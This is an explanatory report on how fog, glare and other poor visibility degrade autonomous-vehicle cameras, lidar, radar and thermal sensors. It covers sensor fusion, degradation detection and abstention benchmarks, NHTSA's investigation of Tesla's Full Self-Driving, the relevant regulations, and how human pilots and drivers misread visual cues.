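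Based on the published precision and recall, for every 100 vehicles in the densest fog, the clear-trained detector found about 25 and made about 11 false detections. With the dark channel prior, it found 44 and made 13. In clear images, it had found 62 and made 15. Fog therefore mainly caused misses, and dehazing recovered some of the missed vehicles but added a few false detections. The researchers did not label objects that resemble vehicles, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the false detections were such objects.

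Training on fog gave the best results at every fog density, and the detector learned to use faint evidence without image restoration. The labels included vehicles up to 100 metres away even when visibility was 50 metres, which could have taught the detector to guess at hidden vehicles. However, it made only about 10 false detections per 100 vehicles in the densest fog, which shows no sign of widespread guessing. Each detector was tested at the density it was trained on, and the scenes were simulated.

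A detector trained on clear photographs may also do badly on restored ones simply because they differ from its training images. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of methods for aerial and satellite images, reports that differences between dehazing methods became much smaller after researchers retrained the detector on dehazed images.

### Dehazing images that are already clear

If a car dehazes every image, its designers also need to know what dehazing does when there is no fog. *From Fog to Failure* (Kumar and Chadha, 2025) describes a system in which a small detector finds promising regions, a network called AOD-NetX dehazes the image with extra attention to those regions, and a larger detector makes the final detections. The system was tested with two versions of the larger detector.

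| Detector | Treatment | mAP, clear | mAP, foggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | None | 0.564 | 0.485 |
| YOLOv5x | AOD-Net | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| YOLOv5x | AOD-NetX and small detector | 0.490 | 0.615 |
| YOLOv8x | None | 0.524 | 0.495 |
| YOLOv8x | AOD-Net | 0.610 | 0.590 |
| YOLOv8x | AOD-NetX and small detector | 0.515 | 0.611 |

The full system did best in fog but lowered accuracy on clear images, by 0.074 for one detector and 0.009 for the other. Kumar and Chadha suggest that AOD-NetX distorted clear images because it was trained mainly on foggy ones, but they did not test this explanation.

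The harm was specific to AOD-NetX. AOD-Net, the simpler network on which it is based, improved detection on clear images about as much as on foggy ones, so much of AOD-Net's benefit in fog may have come from something other than removing fog, such as stronger contrast.

One remedy is to match the dehazing to the fog's density. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) describes a system that does this by classifying the fog in each image as light, medium or heavy. The paper reports better detection on both artificial and real haze, particularly in heavy fog. Such a system still has to identify images that need no dehazing.

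### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it can distinguish a real pedestrian from a flat picture of one. It works in darkness because it supplies its own light. It can also help distinguish road markings from tar, because the glass beads in lane paint return much more of the pulse than tar does.

Fog weakens the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. The fraction of light that survives is

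exp(−2αR)

where R is the distance to the object and α plays the same role as β in the camera formula. If the two coefficients are equal, an object 50 metres away in fog with 100-metre visibility keeps 14 per cent of its contrast for a camera but returns only 2 per cent of the laser light it would return in clear air. In road tests, Kim, Park and Kim (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation*, found that lidar returns from sign materials weakened more in fog with a visibility of 50 metres or less than in rain of 30 to 40 millimetres per hour.

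Fog droplets also reflect part of the pulse back to the sensor, which creates false points in front of the real object. Most lidars keep only the strongest one, two or three reflections in each direction, so if a patch of fog reflects strongly, the object can be missing from the data. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with a lidar that records the whole returning signal. They used a fog machine to put patches of fog in front of vehicles parked 10 to 20 metres away.

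When fog had cut the vehicles' reflections to less than 40 per cent of their usual strength, the true reflection was the strongest in only 11.6 per cent of the laser directions that crossed a vehicle, and among the strongest three in 34.9 per cent. In the lightest fog, where reflections kept at least 70 per cent of their strength, it was among the strongest three in 87.1 per cent. Recording the whole signal preserves the weaker reflections, but the study does not test whether software can use them to recover the vehicles.

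False points from fog can be hard to filter out. A common method deletes points with few neighbours, which works for scattered snowflakes. According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), fog and rain often produce dense curtains of points, which this method keeps because each point has many neighbours. Spray behind a lorry can form a similar curtain, as can exhaust when its water vapour condenses on a cold morning. A compact exhaust plume behind a car may look like a solid obstacle.

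Glass can reflect a lidar's laser pulse onto a person and back, so that the lidar records a "ghost", a mirror image of the person that appears to be behind the glass. In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested a pedestrian detector on 102 frames containing these ghosts. When given the three strongest reflections in each direction, the detector mistook 67.9 per cent of the ghosts for pedestrians. The rate fell to 1.34 per cent after a network trained on the whole signal removed suspected ghosts.

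The 67.9 per cent figure is close to a cue-choice rate, but the test was small and took place in clear weather. Fog could make ghosts less common by weakening reflections that travel farther, but it would also weaken the signal details the filter uses to recognise them.

### Radar

Radar measures the distance, direction and speed of objects from reflected radio waves, so it needs no daylight. Car radars commonly use a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, while Panwar and colleagues give the size of fog droplets as 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. Waves so much longer than the droplets lose little energy in fog, which is why the *FogDrive* simulation leaves radar unaffected.

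Outdoor measurements are less favourable. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, left sensors facing fixed targets at a site in England for about two years. On one foggy morning, radar reflections from three targets steadily weakened while visibility stayed roughly constant, which the researchers attribute to water collecting on the sensor and the targets. Rain of more than 100 millimetres an hour, with some hail, reduced the signal from a target 175 metres away by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its power.

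Radar can also report false objects, called ghosts. *DoGFlow* (2025) explains that roads, guardrails and nearby vehicles can reflect a radar signal on its way to or from an object. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres away. If a signal travels 30 metres to the pedestrian by way of a guardrail and 20 metres straight back, the radar halves the 50-metre total and reports a ghost 25 metres away, in the same direction as the pedestrian. If the signal takes the route in reverse, it returns from the direction of the guardrail, and the ghost appears in that direction instead.

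A ghost generally moves when the real object moves, so movement alone does not reveal it, but the geometry of the reflection can. In *Ghost Points Matter*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied tunnels, where walls make ghosts common. They traced the likely path of each reflection and moved ghost points back to the vehicles that had caused them. Their system reached an F1 score of 93.7 per cent for vehicle detection. The method requires knowing where the reflecting surfaces are, which is easier in a tunnel than on an open street.

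Radar also does little to help a car distinguish lane paint from tar, because neither normally produces a distinct reflection at radar wavelengths. It can help the car detect other vehicles in fog, but not lane lines.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature. A pedestrian on a cold night can stand out clearly with no light at all, and oncoming headlights don't cause glare as they do in an ordinary camera. Fog still absorbs and scatters this radiation. The wavelengths, about a hundredth of a millimetre, are similar to the size of many fog droplets, so the benefit depends on droplet size. Thermal cameras can see farther than ordinary ones through haze and fine droplets, but may have little advantage in fog with large droplets.

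Contrast in a thermal image depends on differences in temperature. On a hot afternoon, a person may be about as warm as the road behind them and almost disappear. In cold weather, a warm exhaust pipe, a dog or a steaming drain can appear as a bright patch that resembles a person, particularly when distance or fog hides its outline. A tar seam in pale concrete can also show up, because the dark material warms faster in the sun. These examples follow from how the sensor works and do not establish how often detectors make such mistakes. Smith and colleagues present results for radar, lidar and an ordinary camera, but not for a thermal camera.

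### How combining sensors can expose a lookalike

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the scene. It works best when the sensors make independent errors. For example, a patch of fog may produce lidar points that look like a solid object but no radar reflection. A radar ghost beyond a guardrail may match nothing in the camera image.

In a hypothetical example, a camera and a lidar each detect 90 per cent of real obstacles and wrongly report one in 5 per cent of empty places. If the car accepts an obstacle only when both sensors report it, the false alarm rate falls to 0.25 per cent, but the detection rate falls to 81 per cent. If it accepts an obstacle when either sensor reports one, it detects 99 per cent of obstacles but has false alarms in almost 10 per cent of empty places. If fog reduces the camera's detection rate to 30 per cent, a car that requires both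 sensors to agree would detect only 27 per cent of obstacles.

These calculations fail if the same cause affects both sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that fusion methods often assume independent faults, and that errors in alignment or software can affect the combined result while every sensor appears healthy. If a camera points 1 degree off its assumed direction, for example, an object 50 metres away will seem to be almost 0.9 metres to one side of its true position. The software might then match a pedestrian in the camera image to the wrong lidar points.

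Weather can also degrade several sensors at once, so they are less independent than their different technologies might suggest. Smith and colleagues found that rain and fog degraded all three types of sensor, and that water on their windows and on targets continued to affect the sensors after heavy rain had stopped. Light rain could blur the camera image as much as a downpour when drops settled on the camera's window.

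### Removing or corrupting one sensor

A network that combines sensors can also learn to depend mainly on one of them. Lidar measures a vehicle's position directly, while a camera network has to infer it, so training in clear weather may strengthen the lidar pathway and leave the camera pathway underdeveloped. This would be another case of training favouring the easiest cue to extract.

*MambaFusion* (2026) tested a network for locating objects in three dimensions by removing one type of sensor at a time. The network kept 85.2 per cent of its mean average precision without cameras and 67.3 per cent without lidar. The researchers had randomly switched off sensors during training so that the network would learn to work without them, and a network trained without this step might have lost more.

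The sensor a system relies on most depends on which sensors it combines. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) also found that camera failures did less harm than lidar failures. When a camera was combined with radar, however, the system relied more on the camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), deliberate attacks on the camera had a strong effect, while the attacks tested on radar had a much weaker one. A car that combines a camera and radar may therefore still depend on its camera in fog.

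Removing a sensor is in one respect an easier test than corrupting one, because software can easily detect a missing signal, while a corrupted sensor keeps sending data that look valid. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a corrupted sensor with an uncorrupted one can give worse results than using the uncorrupted one alone. Sensor failures and gradual misalignment lowered the segmentation scores of leading systems by 5 to 16 percentage points. A network that estimated each sensor's reliability lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, compared with about 5 for an earlier system.

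Other designs select between sensors more explicitly. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) uses one sensor alone when the other is missing or corrupted. *SARFusion* (2026) selects camera, lidar or both for each possible object, based on the whole scene and on the evidence for that object. Selecting sensors for each object makes sense in fog, because a camera may still be reliable for a car 10 metres away but useless for one 80 metres away.

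Even an undamaged extra sensor may add little. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a network that used cameras and lidar, mAP rose by 0.010 in light fog, 0.013 in moderate fog and 0.008 in the densest fog. The gain was smallest in the densest fog, but it should have grown as the fog thickened if radar had been compensating for the other sensors. The simulated radar faced only forwards and covered fewer than half of the labelled vehicles, which limited its possible benefit, but the version with radar also received additional training, which may explain part of the gain.

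### When sensors disagree

Some designers might object that more sensors create more conflicts. If radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the car's software has to select which reading to use. Braking for every false radar detection would be dangerous on a motorway, and always using the camera's reading would make the radar pointless. On this view, a good camera system could be safer alone, and Tesla has removed radar from its cars.

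But removing a sensor to end the conflict doesn't correct the error. If a car has only a camera, and its vision system mistakes fog for an empty road, there is no second reading to contradict it, whereas a disagreement between sensors would at least show that one of them is wrong.

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement does not necessarily show which one is wrong. Suppose that a camera and a lidar are each wrong 5 per cent of the time about whether the road ahead is clear, and that their errors are independent. They disagree in 9.5 per cent of cases, and each is equally likely to be wrong. If fog raises the camera's error rate to 40 per cent but leaves the lidar's at 5 per cent, they disagree in 41 per cent of cases, and the camera is wrong in 93 per cent of those. If fog raises both error rates to 40 per cent, each is again equally likely to be wrong when they disagree.

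The objection is therefore strongest when the software cannot tell how well each sensor is working. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* suggests comparing successive measurements when a single disagreement does not show which sensor is faulty. For example, drifting fog changes shape between measurements, while a parked car does not. If the sensors still disagree, the vehicle can slow down, which shortens the distance over which they must detect obstacles and gives the software more time to resolve the conflict.

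## Detecting that visibility is too poor, and declining to answer

A car can slow down for fog only if its software detects that the fog has affected its sensors. This is called degradation detection. It can lead to abstention, in which the system declines to answer or hands over control because the evidence is too weak. Most vision networks already produce a confidence score that could trigger both, but something that merely looks like the target can raise that score when it should fall.

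### Why confidence is a poor alarm

Suppose that nearly every long, thin, high-contrast stripe in a lane detector's training images was paint. A nearby tar seam keeps most of its contrast in fog, so the detector might call it a line with 95 per cent confidence, even if the real line has worn away completely. The missing line doesn't lower the score, because the score measures how well the visible stripe fits "line" compared with the other permitted answers, not how much of the scene the camera recorded.

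An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a confidence score. If fog hides a lorry, the detector may draw no box and so give no score, which makes its output the same as for an empty road.

Better calibration helps less than one might expect. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 95 per cent of the answers it gives with 95 per cent confidence are right. A common measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

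ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. A system could give 1,000 answers, all with 95 per cent confidence, and get 98 per cent of the 900 from clear images right but only 68 per cent of the 100 from foggy images. Overall, 950 answers would be right, so the ECE would be zero, even though the confidence in fog would be 27 percentage points too high.

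Engineers could calibrate the system separately for fog, which would lower its confidence there to 68 per cent. But suppose that, of 100 foggy images, 65 show paint and the system gets 64 of them right, while the other 35 show only a seam and it gets 4 right. Every answer would then have a confidence of 68 per cent, which matches the system's overall accuracy in fog but doesn't distinguish the images with paint from those with only a seam.

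### Monitoring the image and monitoring the answer

An image monitor checks the quality of the camera's view. It can look for glare by counting pixels at the sensor's maximum value, and for dirt by finding a smear that stays in place while the scene moves. For fog, it can estimate the attenuation coefficient from how quickly contrast falls with distance, then work out how far the system can see. If a detector needs paint to keep at least 10 per cent of its contrast, it can detect paint up to about 59 metres away in fog with 100-metre visibility.

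An answer monitor checks the system's output instead. It may use the confidence score, compare successive video frames, or compare the answers of several networks or sensors. The table gives each kind of monitor's expected behaviour, inferred from how it works.

| Situation | Image monitor | Answer monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fog, no stripe visible | Alarm likely | Alarm likely if confidence falls |
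| Dense fog, seam visible nearby | Alarm likely | No alarm if the seam gives a steady, confident answer |
| Lorry hidden by fog | Alarm likely | No alarm, because there is no answer to check |
| Clear air, worn line beside a crack | No alarm | No alarm if the crack gives a confident answer |
| Clear air, unfamiliar road layout | No alarm | Alarm possible |
| Clear air, fresh snow under a grey sky | False alarm possible | No alarm if the system still finds the lane |

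Monitors for fog and dirt don't detect a worn lane line beside a crack. The Mountain View crash happened in good visibility on a road with a worn line, so either monitor would have detected little. To recognize such a case, the car needs information about the line itself, for example from a map that shows where the paint should be.

Comparing several networks, like comparing several sensors, works only if their errors are independent. If two networks each follow a seam in 40 per cent of foggy conflict cases and their errors are independent, both will follow it in 16 per cent. But networks trained on the same roads may have learned the same shortcut. Both could then follow the seam in close to 40 per cent of cases, and their agreement would be little evidence that they are right.

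An image monitor can also learn a shortcut. If most of the foggy photographs in its training set show cars with their headlights on, it may detect fog by the headlights and miss it when drivers leave them off.

Recognising that an image is damaged is also useless if this does not affect the system's answer, as when systems in the SpaceDG tests guessed confidently about dark photographs.

### Benchmarks that give credit for declining

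Ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing because a refusal scores no better than a wrong answer. Two collections of street images, *ACDC* (2021) and *MUSES* (2024), also take a system's uncertainty into account. The *ACDC* images come from Switzerland, where the streets resemble those in Cityscapes, a set of central European street images. A difference in performance between *ACDC* and Cityscapes therefore reflects the visual conditions more than the location.

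*MUSES* contains 2,500 samples. Each includes a camera image, a corresponding image taken in normal conditions, and data from lidar, radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. Annotators can use this extra information to identify things that the degraded image hides. The labels include maps of how difficult it was to tell what type of thing (such as "car") each part of the image shows, and which individual object it belongs to.

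The usual score for labelling pixels is intersection over union, or IoU. For a class such as "lane marking", it is TP/(TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of pixels correctly given that label, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number of lane-marking pixels given another label. An uncertainty-aware version adds two counts:

U = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

The system declines to label a pixel when its confidence is below a threshold. TI counts the declined pixels that were unreadable, and FI counts those that were readable. A system with a constant confidence of 1 never declines, so both counts are zero and its uncertainty-aware IoU equals the ordinary IoU, as *ACDC* notes. For each class, *ACDC* reports the uncertainty-aware IoU averaged over many thresholds, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary threshold.

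In an invented example, an image contains 100 lane-marking pixels, 60 readable and 40 unreadable. System A labels all of them, gets 54 of the readable pixels and 16 of the unreadable ones right, and scores 0.70. System B declines to label 36 unreadable and 6 readable pixels, and gets 53 of the remaining 58 right. Its 36 refusals on unreadable pixels count as correct, so it scores (53 + 36)/100, or 0.89. Under the ordinary IoU, with refusals counted as misses, it would have scored 0.53 and ranked below System A.

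Declining to label a single pixel earns credit if the annotators marked it unreadable, and labeling it earns credit if the label is right. The best policy is therefore roughly to decline when the pixel is more likely to be marked unreadable than the label is to be right. But a correct guess about an unreadable pixel still earns full credit, so a system that fills in hidden road from context loses little on ordinary streets.

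*MUSES* found that sensors other than the camera help a system label the scene. This supports adding sensors, but better labelling does not by itself show that a system is better at recognising what it cannot identify. Labels for unreadable pixels also do not record whether a lookalike was present. A direct test would select places where the paint is unreadable and a seam is visible, then report how often the system follows the seam and how often it declines to answer.

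### The trade between coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases in which a system gives an answer. Declining to answer the least certain cases lowers coverage and should also lower the error rate among the remaining answers. The invented results below are for a lane detector that processes 1,000 foggy images.

| What the image shows | Confidence | Images | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
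| Paint clearly visible | Above 0.9 | 500 | 10 |
| Seam visible, paint hidden | Above 0.9 | 100 | 80 |
| Paint faint | 0.6 to 0.9 | 250 | 50 |
| No stripe visible | Below 0.6 | 150 | 90 |

The next table compares three policies for refusing, with the seam images included and left out.

| The system answers | Coverage, with seams | Error rate, with seams | Coverage, no seams | Error rate, no seams |
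|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 23.0% | 100% | 16.7% |
| At confidence 0.6 or more | 85% | 16.5% | 83% | 8.0% |
| Above confidence 0.9 | 60% | 15.0% | 56% | 2.0% |

The strictest policy removes most of the errors when the images have no seams. When they do have seams, moving from the middle policy to the strictest makes the system decline 250 more questions, 200 of which it would have answered correctly, and lowers the error rate by only 1.5 points. The errors caused by seams remain because the system gives those wrong answers with high confidence.

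An image monitor could remove some of them. Suppose it blocks 80 of the 100 seam images, where the fog is thickest, and 100 of the 500 images with clearly visible paint. If errors are spread evenly within each group, combining the monitor with the strictest policy lowers the error rate to 5.7 per cent and coverage to 42 per cent.

The right policy depends on how much harm an error does compared with a refusal. The strictest policy avoids 50 more errors than the middle one but adds 250 refusals, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more harm than five refusals. An error that steers a car into a barrier does far more harm than that, but a refusal in a moving car can also be dangerous if nobody is ready to take over.

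Frequent false alarms are another problem. Suppose visibility is too poor for a car's cameras during 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving. A monitor that raises the alarm in 90 per cent of those minutes, and in 2 per cent of the others, produces 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Drivers may learn to ignore it. Its designers could raise the alarm threshold to avoid this, but the monitor would then miss more of the minutes of poor visibility.

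### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects and responds to poor visibility. FSD uses cameras to steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened the investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

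On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The agency must complete this step before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The new opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have had any problem. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

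The alleged defect had also changed since 2024, when it was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, the allegation was that FSD's degradation detection system failed to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla developed this system when it began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021.

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, where alerts were also missing or late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle in its path or had never detected it.

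The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the first phase (2026). When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original and updated systems.

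These documents show that the cars failed to detect objects and failed to recognize that visibility was poor, but they don't show that the cars followed lookalikes. FSD may have treated fog or glare as empty road, filling in the scene from a prior, but the published summaries don't include how the software interpreted what it saw. NHTSA has asked Tesla for video, recreations of the in-car display and the path that FSD planned before each crash. A display showing a lane or an object that wasn't there would be evidence of reliance on a spurious cue.

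Investigators cannot tell from the crash count how dangerous FSD is in fog either. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. To calculate a rate, investigators would also need to know how far the cars had driven in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but those figures would not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

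### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla's main argument for using only cameras is that people drive with their eyes. In the transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (Rev, 2025), chief executive Elon Musk compares the car's cameras and digital neural networks to human eyes and biological neural networks, and says they will have the same strengths and weaknesses. He also argues that Tesla's approach is cheaper, saying that the robotaxi company Waymo chose an "expensive sensor suite" and estimating that a Tesla costs about a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car. A cheaper system can go into many more cars, which matters if it makes driving safer overall.

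Musk has also claimed that radar made the system worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes an earlier post in which he said vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. This could happen if the software gave noisy radar readings too much weight, but not if it weighted them correctly. A comparison made in clear weather would also be weak evidence about fog, where the camera's errors grow.

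The comparison with people supports the claim that a car can drive using vision alone, but it does not show that such a car will be safe in conditions where people also have trouble. Musk concedes in his own version of the comparison that the weaknesses carry over. Detecting degraded camera input also matters more when there is no second sensor to check it against.

According to NHTSA's closing summary, Tesla stated in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The summary gives no technical description or test results. If the term means that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, it could recover differences that processing discards. For example, sunlit paint and asphalt might read 3,000 and 2,900 on a raw scale of 4,096 levels, yet both appear pure white in the processed image. Raw readings would not help where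 both surfaces had reached the sensor's maximum, and they could not restore contrast that fog had removed before the light reached the lens.

### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) contains 24 numbered requests. In one, the agency asks for a technical description of photon counting, its test results, and the hardware and software versions that use it. In others, it asks how far FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which visibility conditions FSD cannot recognise.

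In the letter, NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to recognise a reduction in visibility, to alert the driver and to disengage. For two versions of the degradation detector, it requests the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the thresholds, and the amount of fog, glare and dust in the data. These figures would show how Tesla balanced missed warnings against false ones. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking led to more missed hazards.

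Another request concerns "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The letter does not describe the document's findings, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the change's effect on drivers. Too many false alarms could be a reason to make an alert less intrusive, but a silent yellow message is easier to miss.

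NHTSA is also concerned about what drivers expect. It says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post that says FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also quotes Musk's reply to a post about trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, in which he said FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla whether each claim matches the system's intended and demonstrated abilities.

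The answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the design of the alerts. A timeline up to 13 October in an overview by Digital Trends (2026) lists neither a recall nor an end to this investigation.

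### Slowing down, warning, handing over and stopping

Slowing down is often the best first response, because a slower car needs less distance to stop. If v is the speed, r the reaction time and a the braking deceleration, the stopping distance is

D = v r + v² / (2a)

The table gives the highest speed at which a car could stop before reaching a stationary obstacle. It assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, which might not be possible on a wet or icy road.

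| Distance at which the system detects the obstacle | Software brakes after 1 second | Driver brakes after 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 82 km/h |
| 50 m | 69 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 20 m | 38 km/h | 24 km/h |

A system that can estimate its own detection distance can set its speed accordingly. It may still need to warn the driver, and the warning has to come early. At 108 km/h, a car travels 75 metres during a 2.5-second reaction time, so an alert immediately before a crash gives the driver almost no chance to prevent it.

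Handing over control also works only if the driver is awake and paying attention. Digital Trends notes that people become less vigilant when automation handles routine driving well. It also reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the cabin camera does not monitor the driver in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. Many drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so the glare that impairs the outside cameras can also leave the car unable to check whether the driver is ready.

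Some cars have no driver to take over. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a Tesla robotaxi, in commercial service in Austin since 3 September 2026, that has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. If its sensors degrade, such a car has to slow down, stop or get outside help.

Stopping in fog is also risky, because the next driver may not see the stationary car in time. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer, but the car must find the edge of the road, possibly with the same cameras that have just failed. It therefore needs to start pulling over while it can still see well enough to finish. A system can also decline only part of the task. For example, it might stop steering by a lane line it cannot find but keep braking for vehicles it can detect.

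### What the rules require

The duties depend on how much of the driving the system does. Some definitions in NHTSA's letter come from J3016, SAE International's scale of driving automation. At Level 2, which includes FSD (Supervised), the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives but can ask a person to take over. At Level 4, the system has to reach a safe state without that person's help.

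UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, requires a system to adapt its speed to conditions such as bad weather and to prompt the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt. In that time, a car at 108 km/h covers 300 metres, so the system has to detect worsening visibility long before its sensors stop detecting the road.

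The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design rather than from a fault. Rules that cover only faults would miss much of the problem of poor visibility, because a camera in fog can be working perfectly.

China published its first mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Digital Trends reports that the standard sets performance requirements for responding to hazards, covers interaction with the driver and calls for testing by independent organisations. It would not apply to a system that a driver has to supervise continuously, because it is for higher levels of automation.

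A manufacturer needs approval before it can offer such a system in Europe. The Dutch vehicle authority gave FSD (Supervised) provisional approval in April 2026, and an EU-wide vote could follow in December at the earliest.

US regulators rely more on investigating cars already in use and requiring recalls when they find a defect. In its documents on the Tesla case, NHTSA considers whether the driver had enough time to respond to a warning, but sets no minimum number of seconds. Investigators can often judge whether the time was enough only after a crash.

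## How people misread cues in poor visibility

A driver who takes over from an automated car in fog has much the same poor view of the road as its cameras. People also make mistakes in these conditions, and investigators can ask survivors what they thought they saw. In many cases, the cue the person meant to follow had faded, and they had followed something else without noticing the change.

### False horizons, lone lights and whiteout

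A pilot flying by sight keeps the wings level by comparing them with the horizon. When darkness or haze hides the horizon, the pilot may mistake the sloping top of a cloud bank or a line of lights on the ground for it. If the pilot lines up the wings with a cloud bank that slopes by 5 degrees, an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second will turn through about 30 degrees every minute. The pilot may not feel the tilt begin, because the inner ear does not detect very gradual rotation.

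A false horizon can also make other aircraft appear higher or lower than they are. In 1965, two airliners were on crossing paths near Carmel, New York, at a safe vertical distance of 1,000 feet. Sloping cloud tops made them seem to be at the same altitude, and they collided because the crews maneuvered to avoid each other.

A single light in darkness can appear to move. When there is no fixed background to compare it with, the brain may interpret small eye movements as movement of the light. In 1799, Alexander von Humboldt noticed that stars seemed to swing about, and believed that they really did. In 1857, G. Schweitzer compared the reports of several people watching the same star. They saw it move in different directions, so the movement could not have been in the star.

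When a stationary light seems to move in the dark, people's estimates of how far it has moved shift towards any estimate they overhear, so agreement between two observers may be weak evidence. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Marines mistook the lights of a town about 40 kilometres away for an approaching force. They called in an airstrike on a point they believed was about 15 kilometres away, which destroyed no enemy equipment. An officer later suggested that the lights had only seemed to move.

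In a whiteout, people can't see the horizon, shadows or surface texture. Light reaches the snow from every direction, so a slope casts no shadow and looks the same as the sky behind it. Without these cues, a pilot may rely on a prior, such as the belief that the ground ahead is flat. In 1979, an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight struck Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people on board. The airline had changed the route in the navigation computer without telling the crew, who apparently believed they were heading over flat sea ice.

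On a night approach over water or unlit land, a pilot may see the runway lights but not the ground leading up to them. The pilot then judges height and distance by comparing the runway with the remembered shape of a normal one. This works badly if the runway is unusually wide or narrow. A runway 45 metres wide looks as wide from 750 metres away as a 60-metre runway does from 1,000 metres. A pilot used to the wider runway may feel too high when approaching the narrower one and descend too low.

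### How fog changes apparent speed

Drivers in fog can misjudge their own speed as well as what is in front of them. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, proposed that drivers go too fast in fog because they underestimate their speed. Their evidence came from simulated driving scenes with reduced contrast. In this and similar work, summarised by Sudkamp and Souto (2023), people perceived their speed as slower and had more trouble telling speeds apart when contrast fell across the whole view. They also drove faster when asked to reach a set speed without a speedometer.

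Laboratory studies of simple moving patterns had often found the same effect, although Blakemore and Snowden (1999) mention some contradictory reports in *The effect of contrast upon perceived speed*.

In *Foggy perception slows us down*, Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) objected to how earlier driving studies had simulated fog. Those studies reduced contrast equally at every distance, as a misted windscreen does. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so the researchers compared the two conditions.

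In the first experiment, 12 experienced drivers watched pairs of moving road scenes, each for 700 milliseconds, and chose the faster one. One scene was clear and moved at 40, 60 or 90 km/h. The other was clear, foggy or uniformly faded, and the researchers adjusted its speed until the two seemed equally fast. In the second experiment, ten other drivers learned to hold each of the three speeds in clear conditions, then tried to reproduce them without a speedometer. At each level of severity, the fog and the uniform fading had the same overall contrast.

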